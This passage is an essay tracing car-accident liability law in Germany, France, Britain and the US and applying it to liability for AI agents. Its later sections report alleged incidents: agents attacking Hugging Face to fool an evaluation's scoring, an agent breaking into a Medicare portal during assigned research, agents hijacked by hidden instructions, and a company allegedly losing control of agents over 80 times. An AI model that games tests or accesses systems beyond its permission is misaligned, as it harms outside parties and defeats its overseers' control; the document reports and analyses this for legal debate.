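German lawmakers already had a model in railway law. In 1838 Prussia, which then had 34 km of track, made railway companies pay for accidents unless they could prove that the victim was at fault or that the cause was external and unavoidable. The statute said that the danger of railways did not count as such a cause. German lawyers have justified rules of this kind on the grounds that whoever exposes others to a new danger should guarantee them against it, and can usually reduce the danger and spread the cost through prices and insurance (Brüggemeier 2012, *Risk and Strict Liability*).

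A group of deputies in the Reichstag, the German parliament, asked for a law that would make whoever ran a car pay unless he proved the victim's own fault or force majeure. Force majeure meant an outside event, such as an earthquake, that no precaution could have prevented. The Act of May 1909 was milder. Under section 7, if a car in operation killed or injured someone or damaged property, its keeper had to pay unless he proved that the accident was unavoidable.

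The keeper was whoever ran the car on his own account and had control of it, usually the owner. A driver who was not the keeper owed money unless he could prove that he was not at fault. If the victim had been careless too, the court reduced the payment in proportion, where a British court might have refused it entirely.

The Act protected people outside the car. It did not cover passengers, anyone working on the car, or people hit by a vehicle that could not exceed 20 km an hour. If someone took the car without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person was liable instead of the keeper. Lawmakers later kept the keeper liable as well if his carelessness had let the other person take the car. Under the German rule, Rosa Lewis's claim against the car's owner in Atlanta would have depended on whether he knew that the car was out.

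The Act also capped payments to keep insurance affordable. For one person killed or injured, the keeper owed at most 50,000 marks as a lump sum or 3,000 marks a year, and for damaged property at most 10,000 marks. He owed nothing for pain and suffering. A legal column reproduced by Zwischengas, an archive of old motoring magazines, works through a case in which a chauffeur was at fault but his employer was not. The chauffeur had to pay the full claim, including damages for pain, while the employer, as keeper, paid only 10,000 marks and 3,000 a year. The victim was sure of a limited sum from the employer, but could collect the rest only if the chauffeur had the money. Caps were still in place in 1977, when a bill in the Bundestag, the German parliament, proposed doubling them.

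Austria had passed a similar law in 1908. According to a survey of European law that Lord Sankey gave the House of Lords in 1932, an Austrian motorist could escape liability by proving force majeure or the fault of a third person.

These laws were probably easier to pass while motor vehicles were rare. Germany had about 10,000 cars and 15,000 motorcycles in 1907, so few voters expected to pay under the new rule. When the British Parliament took up the same question in the 1930s, it had to consider the interests of two million motorists.

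### What counted as unavoidable

One of the two parts of the German defence required that no defect in the car or failure of its machinery, however well hidden, had caused the accident. So a German keeper could not have escaped liability, as the London laundry did, by pointing to a recent overhaul.

If the accident resulted from the behaviour of the victim, an animal or an outsider, the keeper also had to show that he and the driver had taken every care the circumstances required. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court, had to define that care. Von Gadow (2002), in *Die Zähmung des Automobils durch die Gefährdungshaftung* ("The taming of the car through strict liability"), studied the court's complete rulings, many of which researchers could not consult until the 1990s. He treats a January 1915 decision as the leading one, and shows that the court examined how the keeper had chosen and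 supervised his driver as well as how the driver had behaved.

Austrian law later used the same expression, and the country's supreme court, the OGH (1962), explained that the accident had to be one that even an especially careful driver could not have avoided. The duty began before there was any danger, because such a driver would not have got into a dangerous position.

An Austrian court would consider more than the legal speed in the case of the child who steps out nine yards in front of a car. It would also ask whether an especially careful driver, seeing parked cars and a school, would already have slowed to 10 miles an hour, at which he could have stopped in time.

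Even so, the rule was closer to a severe form of negligence, in which the keeper had to disprove fault, than to full strict liability. If the driver met that very high standard and the car was sound, an innocent pedestrian received nothing. German lawmakers replaced the defence with force majeure in 2002, nearly a century after the deputies had asked for that change.

### The Jand'heur decision

France had no comparable statute. Its civil code of 1804 made people liable for damage caused by their own acts, and article 1384 added damage caused by "things in one's keeping". The drafters seem to have meant those words only as an introduction to the articles that followed, on animals and collapsing buildings. In 1896, after a boiler exploded on a tugboat and killed a mechanic, the Cour de cassation, the country's highest civil court, ruled that the words were themselves a basis for liability.

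In April 1925 a lorry belonging to a department store in Belfort knocked down a girl named Lise Jand'heur. The appeal judges who heard her family's claim refused to apply article 1384. They reasoned that damage done by a car under a driver's control was caused by the driver and not by a "thing", so the family had to prove that he had been careless.

The Cour de cassation rejected this reasoning on 13 February 1930. It held that the code made no distinction between things moved by people and things that moved by themselves, and did not require the thing to have a defect. The keeper was presumed liable unless he proved force majeure or another outside cause for which he was not responsible. Proving that he was not at fault, or that the cause was unknown, was not enough.

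The French rule was stricter than the German Act because even a driver who had done nothing wrong could have to pay, and it set no caps on compensation. But in 1941 the French court held that the owner of a stolen car no longer had it in his keeping. Ernst, in *The Development of Traffic Liability*, dates the growth of French strict liability to the 1920s and 1930s, and contrasts it with English law, which continued to require fault.

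### Traction engines and motor buses

English judges had their own precedent for strict liability. In the 1860s John Rylands had a reservoir built on his land. The contractors failed to seal some old mine shafts beneath it, and the water burst through into Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable in 1868. Under the rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does. Public feeling may have contributed to the decision, because burst dams had killed 78 people at Holmfirth in 1852 and at least 238 at Sheffield in 1864.

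In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), the courts applied this principle to a machine on the road. Sparks from a traction engine had set fire to a farmer's property. The engine's owner had to pay, even though the engine complied with the Locomotive Acts and nobody had used it carelessly. Lord Justice Bramwell reasoned that a machine's profits should cover the damage it does. If they could not, the machine was "mischievous to the public, and ought to be suppressed".

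Motor buses were the obvious next candidate for strict liability because they skidded on wet streets even when driven carefully. *Motor-cars and the Rule in Rylands v. Fletcher* mentions that the magazine *The Autocar* printed a barrister's opinion in 1906 that liability for skidding was strict, which the editor called regrettable. Spencer concludes that before the First World War the English courts came "within a whisker" of making car owners pay for all the damage their cars did.

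*Wing v. London General Omnibus Company* (1909) settled the question the other way. Wing was riding in a bus at about 5 miles an hour when it skidded on a greasy road and hit an electric lamp post. She hurt her foot while trying to get out. There was no evidence at trial of bad driving, but the jury found for her because the company had sent out a bus it knew was prone to skidding. The judge overruled the jury, and she appealed.

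The Court of Appeal accepted that someone could create a special danger on a road as well as on their own land, but it saw no evidence that buses were unmanageable enough to qualify. The judges thought that all vehicles had faults, and that buses at least had better brakes than horse-drawn vehicles and no horses to take fright or fall. Wing had not proved negligence, so the claim failed.

The judges were comparing the bus with a horse-drawn one, much as courts had compared cars with carriages in the frightened-horse cases. Wing was a passenger who had chosen to ride and paid her fare, but her case also set the rule for pedestrians, who had done neither. An older argument for treating pedestrians the same way came from Mr Justice Blackburn, whose words became the rule in *Rylands*. He had said that people who use a highway accept the risk of accidents that nobody could prevent. This was reasonable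 when everyone on the road imposed similar risks on everyone else, but it was harder to defend once drivers imposed much greater risks on pedestrians than pedestrians imposed on them.

The Court of Appeal confirmed in 1919 that traction engines remained under strict liability. A farmer whose barn caught fire from a passing engine could therefore recover without proving fault, but a child run over by a bus had to prove it.

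### Lord Danesfort's bills

Lord Danesfort, a barrister and former Conservative MP, tried to change this by statute. His first bill, in 1932, allowed pedestrians and cyclists to claim compensation without proving negligence, unless their own negligence had caused the accident. It excluded collisions between motorists because both sides had insurers to represent them. The House of Lords approved the bill in principle at second reading by 22 votes to 8.

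A second version passed the same stage in 1933 by 31 to 2 and went to a committee of seven peers. After hearing twenty witnesses, the committee unanimously backed the principle and changed the details. Victims partly to blame would receive reduced damages, and those solely to blame would receive nothing. That November the bill stalled when only 27 peers voted on an amendment, too few for a valid vote. Danesfort introduced a third bill in 1934. It passed its second reading by 19 to 14 and went to the Commons on 26 June, but the government had already said it would find no time for it there.

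Supporters of strict liability argued partly that fault was hard to prove. Viscount Cecil read the House of Lords a report from Poplar Hospital in east London, which had received no payment for any injured child in the first year of compulsory insurance. Insurers had to pay a hospital's charges only when the motorist was liable, and Cecil thought it absurd to suppose that every child had been to blame. Sankey pointed out that the law already made people who kept tigers pay without proof of negligence, and saw nothing revolutionary in extending this rule to a potentially dangerous machine.

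Danesfort's best argument concerned accidents that were nobody's fault. In Hansard (1934) he asked whether the injured pedestrian, usually poor, should bear the whole loss, or whether two million insured motorists should share it. The committee had likewise described compensation as a duty of motorists as a group more than of the individual driver. A blameless driver would pay only a somewhat higher premium, which answers the complaint that he would suffer.

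Opponents still thought the bill was unjust. A car had recently knocked down Lord Darling, a retired judge. He said he had made no claim because the driver had done nothing wrong, and he complained that the bill would take money from a man who had no more to do with the injury than "the man in the moon". Earl Howe, a racing driver, imagined a cyclist who was killed when he ran into a parked car while avoiding a pedestrian. The car's owner might have to pay even though he was at home at the time. This was a fair criticism of the drafting, but a narrower definition of "use" would have dealt with it.

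Lord Mount Temple, a former transport minister, objected that the law would divide road users into "sheep and goats". If a farmer's gig hurt a motorist, the motorist would have to prove negligence, but if the car hurt the farmer, the farmer would not have to. Cecil replied that cars caused the slaughter, and that Parliament could extend the rule when gigs did the same.

Opponents also cited an analysis in which police blamed the pedestrian for 76% of 885 fatal pedestrian accidents in London in 1930. That figure deserves little weight, because the dead pedestrians could not give their side. But many of them were surely careless, and these bills would have paid less or nothing for their deaths.

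The government's objections in June 1934 were more practical. The Earl of Plymouth told the House of Lords that premiums would rise, though the insurers had refused to estimate by how much. He also thought the bill might make motorists less careful, because losing a case would no longer show that a driver had done wrong. And it put the burden on the owner, who might not be legally responsible for the driver. A reluctance to depart from the common law underlay these objections. Parliament had already done so for workplace accidents and damage from aircraft, but Plymouth considered the injustice to careful motorists a sufficient reason to reject the bill. A wider bill in 1976 also failed to become law.

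### When careful driving still does too much harm

Bramwell's remark about unprofitable machines contains an economic argument that hardly came up in the debates on the bills. The economist Steven Shavell worked out that argument formally in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

Suppose a trip is worth £10 to a driver, and taking care costs him £1, perhaps in lost time. The expected harm to a bystander is £20 if the driver is careless and £12 if he takes care. The table shows what each choice is worth to the driver under the two rules, and to the driver and the bystander together.

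| Choice | Driver's gain under fault | Driver's gain under strict liability | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Drive carefully | £9 | −£3 | −£3 |
| Drive carelessly | −£10 | −£10 | −£10 |

Under the fault rule a careful driver owes nothing, so he spends £1 on care, makes a trip worth £10 to him and gains £9. The bystander bears £12 of expected harm, so the two together are £3 worse off than if the driver had stayed at home. Under strict liability the driver would pay £13 in care and expected compensation, more than the trip is worth, so he stays at home. If the trip were worth £15, he would still go, and would be £2 ahead after paying for care and compensation.

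Negligence and strict liability both give a driver a reason to drive carefully, but only strict liability also gives him a reason to consider driving less. Economists call the amount he drives his activity level. In principle a court could find that the trip itself was careless, but it would have to work out what the trip was worth to him. Courts look at how a person drove, and almost never at whether he should have made the trip.

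Strict liability weakens victims' incentive to avoid accidents. Howe feared that pedestrians would "stroll across the street" without a care if somebody else always paid. Danesfort interrupted to ask whether they would like being killed. Fear of injury answers most of Howe's concern where the harm is a broken leg or worse, and reducing the damages of careless victims deals with much of the rest. But someone who walks carefully along a dangerous road for no good reason can still expect full compensation. Strict liability therefore makes most sense where the danger depends mainly on what the injurer does, as it does between a car and a person on foot.

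Some of a trip's benefits may also go to others. Suppose the driver is a doctor, and the £10 trip is worth another £5 to a patient who cannot pay. The trip is now worth making, since £15 exceeds £13, but under strict liability the doctor would still stay at home. Bramwell would reply that the people who benefit can pay for the harm out of their gains. That works for bus passengers, who pay fares, but less well for charity or research.

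Another objection to strict liability is the cost of handling claims. More people can claim, but each case is simpler because nobody argues about the driving. If 60 injured people each spend £200 fighting over fault, the total is £12,000. If 100 people claim without that argument at £100 each, it is £10,000. Slightly different numbers would reverse the result, so this objection cannot settle the question without evidence.

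In the case of cars, insurance weakens the argument more seriously. Third-party insurance for a small car cost about £6 a year in the early 1930s, according to Spencer. The owner paid the same premium whether he made ten trips or a thousand. A higher premium might have persuaded some people not to own a car, but it would not have stopped an owner from making the £10 trip.

### Careful operators and too many agents

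The activity-level argument suits AI agents better than it suited motorists in one respect, because agents' activity is easier to measure. An operator's records show how many agents it runs, for how long and with what permissions, and an insurer could base its premiums on them. Insurers in 1932 had no comparably detailed record of each car's use.

Suppose an overnight web search by an AI agent is worth $50 to a company. Even with every reasonable precaution, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $80,000 of damage to a stranger's system, an expected harm of $80 a night. Under the fault rule the company would not have to pay for that damage, so it will run the agent every night. Under strict liability it will run the agent only for tasks worth more than the expected harm, or will make it safer first. The same reasoning applies to how many agents a company runs. A negligence court can ask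 whether a company supervised its 1,200 agents properly, but would seldom ask whether it needed 1,200.

Under strict liability, the court also would not have to estimate that one chance in 1,000, the kind of number that made the clinic's negligence claim so uncertain. The company makes its own estimate and bears the cost if it is too low. This may be the strongest reason to use strict liability for a technology that changes so fast.

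The fairness objection returns if employers must pay for all harm by agents but only for careless harm by clerks. Suppose a clerk's mistakes do $100 of damage a month to outsiders, and the employer has to pay $30 of it because only some of the mistakes are careless. An agent doing the same work causes $60 of damage, all of which the employer must pay. The clerk then costs the employer less but is worse for everyone else. Mount Temple's farmer with the gig had a similar point. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting strict liability to work that people do not do in the same way, such as work done by hundreds of copies at once.

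Sankey's worry about trivial claims also applies to AI agents. He asked whether a motorist should pay when his car splashed mud into a pedestrian's eye. Crawlers and agents impose small costs on millions of websites every day, and a rule that covered all of them would produce more claims than courts could hear. Requiring a minimum amount of damage, or proof that the agent entered a system without permission, would exclude most of these claims.

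### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts could apply an existing form of strict liability to AI without a new statute. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes it as covering unusual activities that create a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Blasting is the standard example. For AI, one of these two main conditions favors strict liability and the other weighs against it.

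The first is that reasonable care cannot remove the danger. This puts a developer in an awkward position, because arguing that proper precautions can control its agents helps to show that a break-in resulted from carelessness, while arguing that nobody can yet control them reliably helps to show that the activity is abnormally dangerous.

The second condition is that the activity is uncommon, and the history of the car is discouraging on this point. Cars were rare in 1905, but the argument that they were dangerous instrumentalities failed in *Lewis v. Amorous*, and within twenty years they were too common to qualify. AI agents are spreading faster than cars did, so if a court waits, booking hotels by agent may already be an ordinary activity. The court could still class a narrower activity as abnormally dangerous, such as switching off a model's safeguards to test its ability to attack computers.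 That category would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but not the Medicare breach.

The doctrine also covers only physical harm to people and property, so victims who lost money or data would do no better under it than in a negligence claim. The German Act of 1909 listed the harms it covered, and a statute on agents would likewise have to list lost data and repair costs.

Weil and his colleagues want strict liability for a subset of AI harms, combined with compulsory insurance for some uses. They would tighten the rules for AI agents and relax them for technologies that prove safer than what they replace, such as future self-driving cars. One reason is that failures of skill should become rarer as models improve, while failures of alignment, in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal, may become more harmful.

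Another proposal is to award larger punitive damages for risks too big to insure. If a system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million. A developer worth $10 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss from a lawsuit is at most $1 million. Extra damages in smaller cases that revealed the same danger could supply some of the missing incentive. The German cap did the opposite, limiting payments to what insurers could bear. American courts would probably resist the proposal, because they normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has limited their size relative to the actual harm.

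A developer with no money, or one that cannot be found, would not care about either rule.

### Laws and bills in late 2026

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a regulation that closely resembled the German Act of 1909. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have had to pay for harm without proof of fault, and could have avoided payment by showing force majeure but not by showing due care. The draft capped payments at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses, and made insurance compulsory. The European Commission instead proposed milder rules on evidence in 2022, which it has since withdrawn.

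Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, appears to go further by requiring a business that deploys a high-risk system to compensate people the system harms, even if the business followed the rules.

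Neither the European Union nor any American state appears to have adopted a general rule of strict liability for AI agents. A bill introduced in Rhode Island's Senate in 2025 would have come close, but it did not pass. It would have made developers pay for injuries to people who were not using the model, without proof that the developer had been careless. Claimants would have had to show that the model's action would be a civil wrong if a person had done it, and that the user had not intended it. Like Danesfort's bills, it protected only outsiders. The Medicare breach would meet the bill's terms if the courts counted stolen files as an injury.

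## Owners and manufacturers

Under the fault rule, a bystander could prove the driver careless and still collect nothing because the driver had no money. Chauffeurs lived on wages, and a borrower like Percy Pybus might own nothing worth seizing. The car's owner could usually pay, and its manufacturer certainly could. German and Austrian law made the keeper directly liable. American victims' lawyers had to find legal grounds to hold first the owner and then the manufacturer liable, and establishing the manufacturer's liability took much longer.

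### The joyriding chauffeur

The rule Judge Powell applied in *Lewis v. Amorous*, that an employer paid only for harm done on the employer's business, was older than the car. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked down a man crossing a London street, and its driver may have made a detour to visit a friend. The judge told the jury that a master must pay if his servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant is "going on a frolic of his own".

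In *Fiocco v. Carver* (1922), a New York truck driver was supposed to return to a garage on the west side of Manhattan after a delivery on Staten Island. Instead he went to see his mother on the east side, stopped at a street carnival and visited a pool room. When he started the truck again, he injured a boy who was climbing on it. The state's highest court held that the driver had left his employer's business and had not yet returned to it, so the boy could not collect from the truck's owners.

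The rule seemed fair to the employer, who had not asked for the trip. It made less sense to the person in the road, because the same truck and driver would have hurt the boy just as badly on the way to a delivery.

The claim also depended on facts that only the other side knew. New York's courts let a jury infer from the number plate that a car was on its owner's business, but the owner could rebut this, usually with the chauffeur's support. Jain wonders whether employers pressured chauffeurs to say that they had disobeyed orders. A chauffeur who wanted to keep his job and had no savings to lose had good reason to go along, though nobody can now tell how often this happened. Jain adds that car owners lobbied to reduce their liability for chauffeurs and relatives further.

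### The family purpose doctrine

Sons and daughters raised the same problem as chauffeurs, because a father was not normally liable for a grown child's driving. From about 1910, courts in many American states addressed this with the family purpose doctrine. If the head of a household kept a car for the family's use and pleasure, anyone in the family who drove it with permission counted as his agent. The courts reasoned that a father who provided a car for his family's pleasure had made that pleasure part of his business, so a son driving to a dance was acting on his behalf.

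The family purpose doctrine relied on a fiction of agency, and some judges nearly admitted it. Tennessee's Supreme Court said in *King v. Smythe* (1918) that doing justice between the parties mattered more than preserving a theory of agency. New York's highest court rejected the doctrine in 1917. Georgia adopted it in 1915, eight years after *Lewis v. Amorous*, but it would probably not have helped Rosa Lewis, because Pybus was the son's friend, not a member of the household.

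In Washington, D.C., a family friend borrowed a car and injured a bystander, who lost in *Turoff v. Burch* (1931) because of the same gap. One judge dissented, calling a car in careless or inexperienced hands "nothing short of a public menace" in a passage Jain quotes. He thought the victim's right to sue the borrower was not enough, because everyone knew that "in many instances such a person is financially irresponsible". His argument also applied to chauffeurs and sons, and it did not rely on a fiction about whose business the driver was on.

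### Florida in 1920 and New York in 1924

Florida's Supreme Court had already accepted that argument in *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920). A company had let an employee have its car, and he injured Anderson while using it for his own purposes. The judges reasoned that a car was harmless when parked but very dangerous on a highway, as the legislature had recognised by regulating speed, brakes and lights. An owner who let someone else drive one therefore had to pay if that person drove carelessly. Judge Powell in Georgia had joked that people should fear drivers and not cars, but the Florida court treated the danger of bad drivers as a reason to make owners pay.

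Florida called the car a "dangerous instrumentality", the label that Mrs Lewis's lawyers had wanted, but its rule was milder than theirs because the victim still had to prove that the driver had been careless. The owner could not avoid liability by showing that the driver had broken an agreement, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 1959 in a case about a rental car with an unauthorised driver. Only something like theft would excuse the owner.

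New York reached a similar result by statute in 1924. The law made owners liable for injuries caused by the negligence of anyone driving with their permission, express or implied, "in the business of such owner or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" made the owner liable even when a chauffeur was driving for his own pleasure, provided that he had permission for the trip. Other states passed similar laws.

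The table shows whether the owner had to pay when a careless driver hit someone.

| Who was driving | Ordinary employer's rule | Family purpose doctrine | New York from 1924 | Florida from 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur on the owner's errand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chauffeur on a pleasure trip, with permission | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chauffeur on a pleasure trip, against orders | No | No | Usually no | Usually yes |
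| Son on his way to a dance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Friend who borrowed the car | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thief | No | No | No | No |

New York's law could also apply to owners who had stayed in another state. In *Young v. Masci* (1933), a New Jersey man had lent his car to someone who drove it to New York and hit a pedestrian. New Jersey law would have excused the owner, but the US Supreme Court held that New York could make him pay because he had let the borrower take the car anywhere.

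In 2003 several carmakers stopped leasing cars in New York because state law made a leasing company, as the car's legal owner, pay for its customers' accidents. Two years later Congress barred states from making rental and leasing companies pay merely because they owned the car. Since 1999 Florida has capped what most private owners owe. Britain never imposed this kind of liability on owners and relied on insurance instead.

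### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Even under the old rule, an employer could often be held liable for harm it had not told its driver to cause. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival bus and overturned it. The company had given its drivers written orders not to obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because the driver was trying to win passengers for it. A company whose AI agent damages a stranger's system will be tempted to argue, as the chauffeur's employer did, that it gave no such instruction.

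The agent in the Medicare breach resembles that driver, because it broke into the portal while doing research on medical spending that OpenAI had assigned. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to a frolic, at least on METR's account, because the agents were trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, which defeated the purpose of OpenAI's test.

But the reasons for excusing the employer hardly apply to an agent, so New York's phrase "or otherwise" would suit agents better than it suited people. A chauffeur had free time, and the victim could at least sue him. An agent is never off duty, because it runs on the computing power, access and task that the operator has given it. If the operator does not have to pay, the victim has nobody else to claim from except perhaps the developer.

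A law for agents could not simply copy the 1924 statute, which made owners pay only if the driver had been negligent, because an agent has no legal duty of care to breach. The Rhode Island bill of 2025 suggests testing instead whether the same act would have been a civil wrong if a person had done it. A permission requirement could also let operators escape liability by writing "do not access other people's systems" into every set of instructions and then saying that the agent had acted without permission. Florida's approach avoids this by treating a breach of the owner's conditions as a matter between the owner and the driver.

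The thief's counterpart is someone who hijacks an agent with hidden instructions. In *Ross v. Hartman*, decided in Washington, D.C., in 1943, a driver had broken a local rule by leaving a truck unlocked in an alley with the key in it. Within two hours a thief had taken the truck and run someone down, and the court made the truck's owner pay. Operators who let an agent obey any text it comes across while it holds a company's passwords are careless in a similar way, so making them pay for what a hijacker does is less harsh than it seems.

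California's Assembly Bill 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, deals with part of this. Under it, the marketing company in the clinic example could not defend against the claim by saying its agent had decided on its own to delete the appointments.

A defendant may still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was at fault. A company can therefore cite its agent's unpredictability as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. Because the ban covers both developers and operators, it does not settle which of them should pay.

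### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its agents' attacks. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seems meant to pre-empt any frolic argument. It dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

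Those 80 cases matter legally because AB 316 still lets a defendant argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. If the Hugging Face attack had been the first, OpenAI could have made that argument with some force. The number alone does not show how serious the other cases were, and the complaint alleges that the company refused to give details.

The state relies on two laws. One forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, which the state alleges include OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards. The other covers public nuisance, which is interference with something the whole public is entitled to use, traditionally by blocking a road or fouling a river. This suits a complaint about shared infrastructure. The state argues that people who rely on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments", which is a fair description of an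 externality.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Pointing to other laboratories would be a weak defence to negligence, for the reason Judge Hand gave about tugs without radios. The reports and safeguards may carry more weight with a judge deciding whether a court order is still necessary.

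The case is at an early stage. In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta explained why he had filed it, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The press had reported no ruling by early December.

Even if California wins, Hugging Face and Services Australia would not receive compensation, because the state is seeking orders and penalties, not damages on their behalf. Hugging Face has not brought its own claim. Its chief executive said there should be a way to hold such companies accountable but ruled out legal action "at this time", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). A company that does business with OpenAI and suffered limited damage may have more to lose than gain from a lawsuit.

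Four non-profit groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a single suit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists strangers whom agents allegedly troubled, including a university library that one tried to hack and a Philadelphia police department that received a false report. It too asks only for court orders. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI goes further by pleading negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. That suit mostly concerns ChatGPT's own users, but it also cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University, whose victims were bystanders.

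Some lawyers doubt that existing law can deal with harms caused by AI agents. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points to the difficulty over intent in hacking law. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

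### The threshing machine and the Buick

For most of the nineteenth century, a manufacturer that carelessly made a dangerous product was liable only to the person who had bought it directly. Lawyers called this the privity rule, after the term for the relationship between parties to a contract. *The Tort Revolution* (Drake, 2010) begins with a Missouri case. In August 1888, a man named Heizer was helping a farmer with a new threshing machine when its cylinder broke apart and a piece struck him in the head, killing him. His widow sued the manufacturer and lost in 1892 because the company had sold the machine to the farmer and had no contract with Heizer.

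The Missouri court would have made an exception for something inherently dangerous, such as a poisonous drug, but it likened the thresher to a handsaw. Judge Powell took much the same view of the car fifteen years later.

A lawsuit over a car led to the end of the privity rule, under which manufacturers were generally not liable for negligence to people they had no contract with. Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was thrown out and injured when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had no contract with him and had bought the wheel from another company, but an ordinary inspection would have found the flaw. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court let him recover from Buick.

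Judge Cardozo reasoned that a product is dangerous if it is reasonably certain to put people in peril when carelessly made. If the manufacturer also knows that people other than the direct buyer will use it without testing it again, the manufacturer must make it carefully, whether or not it has a contract with them. Buick's direct buyer was the dealer, who was almost sure not to drive the car around. Buick was responsible for the finished car, so it could not shift the blame to the wheel's maker.

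Cardozo wrote about people who used the product, as MacPherson did. His reasoning could also cover a pedestrian hit by a car with a bad wheel, and a widely used 1934 summary of American law extended the manufacturer's duty to people near a product's probable use. But injured bystanders still had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless, and few could find out what had happened in a factory years before.

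### Bystanders win the same claim

In the 1960s American courts stopped requiring people injured by products they had bought or used to prove that the manufacturer had been careless. Under strict products liability, which California adopted in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), victims still had to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. At first it was unclear whether this rule covered bystanders, who had neither bought nor used the product.

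In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that a car's manufacturer and dealer could be strictly liable to bystanders as well. Sandra Elmore was driving her nearly new Rambler when it veered across the road and hit an oncoming car, killing a man named Waters. The victims' lawyers argued that the drive shaft had come loose because of a defect. Neither Waters nor his wife had any connection with the Rambler.

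The court thought bystanders deserved, if anything, more protection than buyers, because buyers can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker and bystanders cannot. Bridget Driscoll was at the same disadvantage compared with the people taking demonstration rides, but American courts took seventy years to treat it as a reason to compensate bystanders. Courts in most other states followed.

Historians disagree about why product law changed. Drake describes a revolution led by a small group of judges and law professors who had absorbed the reforming ideas of the early twentieth century. Gifford sees the change as one of the long-term effects of industrial machinery. The timing supports Drake, since dangerous cars were common forty years before 1963. But Gifford better explains why the reformers had a case, because victims found it harder to prove carelessness as products became more complicated.

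### The parked cars

The claim that benefited Waters's family concerned a defect in one car. A design defect is harder to claim, because it means that every car of a model is more dangerous than it has to be, even when built exactly as planned. Bystanders had an interest in such claims because the shape of a bonnet or bumper affects how badly a car injures the people it hits. In 1909 L. C. Noble patented a fender with a scoop that would drop automatically if the main fender failed to pick up the person in front. Jain cites a 1973 estimate that one car in 25 would injure a pedestrian in a collision before it was scrapped, so manufacturers could hardly call such collisions unforeseeable.

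Jain studies three claims by children who ran into parked cars, so bad driving was not at issue. The manufacturers won all three. In *Hatch v. Ford* (1958), a six-year-old walking along a Californian road without a pavement lost an eye on a nine-inch radiator ornament. In *Kahn v. Chrysler* (1963), a seven-year-old in Texas cycled into the tail fin of a 1957 Dodge and hurt his temple. In *Nacci v. Volkswagen* (1974), a child in Delaware cycled into a glass headlight, which cut the tendons of the knee.

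The Hatch family also cited a California statute that forbade anyone to sell or operate a car with an ornament that stuck out beyond the radiator grille. The court said the statute did not protect people in Charles Hatch's position, since nobody was operating the parked car. It also worried that juries would otherwise decide, after an accident, how cars should be designed. The Texas court relied on *Hatch* and held that Chrysler did not have to make a car that was safe for a child to cycle into.

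Jain calls these decisions illogical, because parked cars stand in streets where children play, and a fin at the height of a child's head is an obvious hazard. The courts' reluctance is easier to understand in cases that don't involve ornaments. Every car is hard, and a jury that sees only one injured child will not see how much a softer bumper would have cost everyone else. But courts could address this by asking whether a safer design was available at a reasonable price, and an ornament serves no purpose that would justify the loss of an eye.

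Some bystanders had more success suing over a vehicle's design. In *Passwaters v. General Motors* (1972), a federal appeals court let a motorcycle passenger sue over decorative blades that stuck out from a Buick's hubcaps and had cut her leg. Nobody seems to have counted how many such claims failed, but in those that succeeded, the dangerous part was usually a decoration that the manufacturer could have left off. Claims that a whole vehicle was too heavy or too high fared worse. Jain argues that this is why makers of large sport utility vehicles could advertise the vehicles' safety for occupants without paying for the danger to people outside.

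### The safety law of 1966

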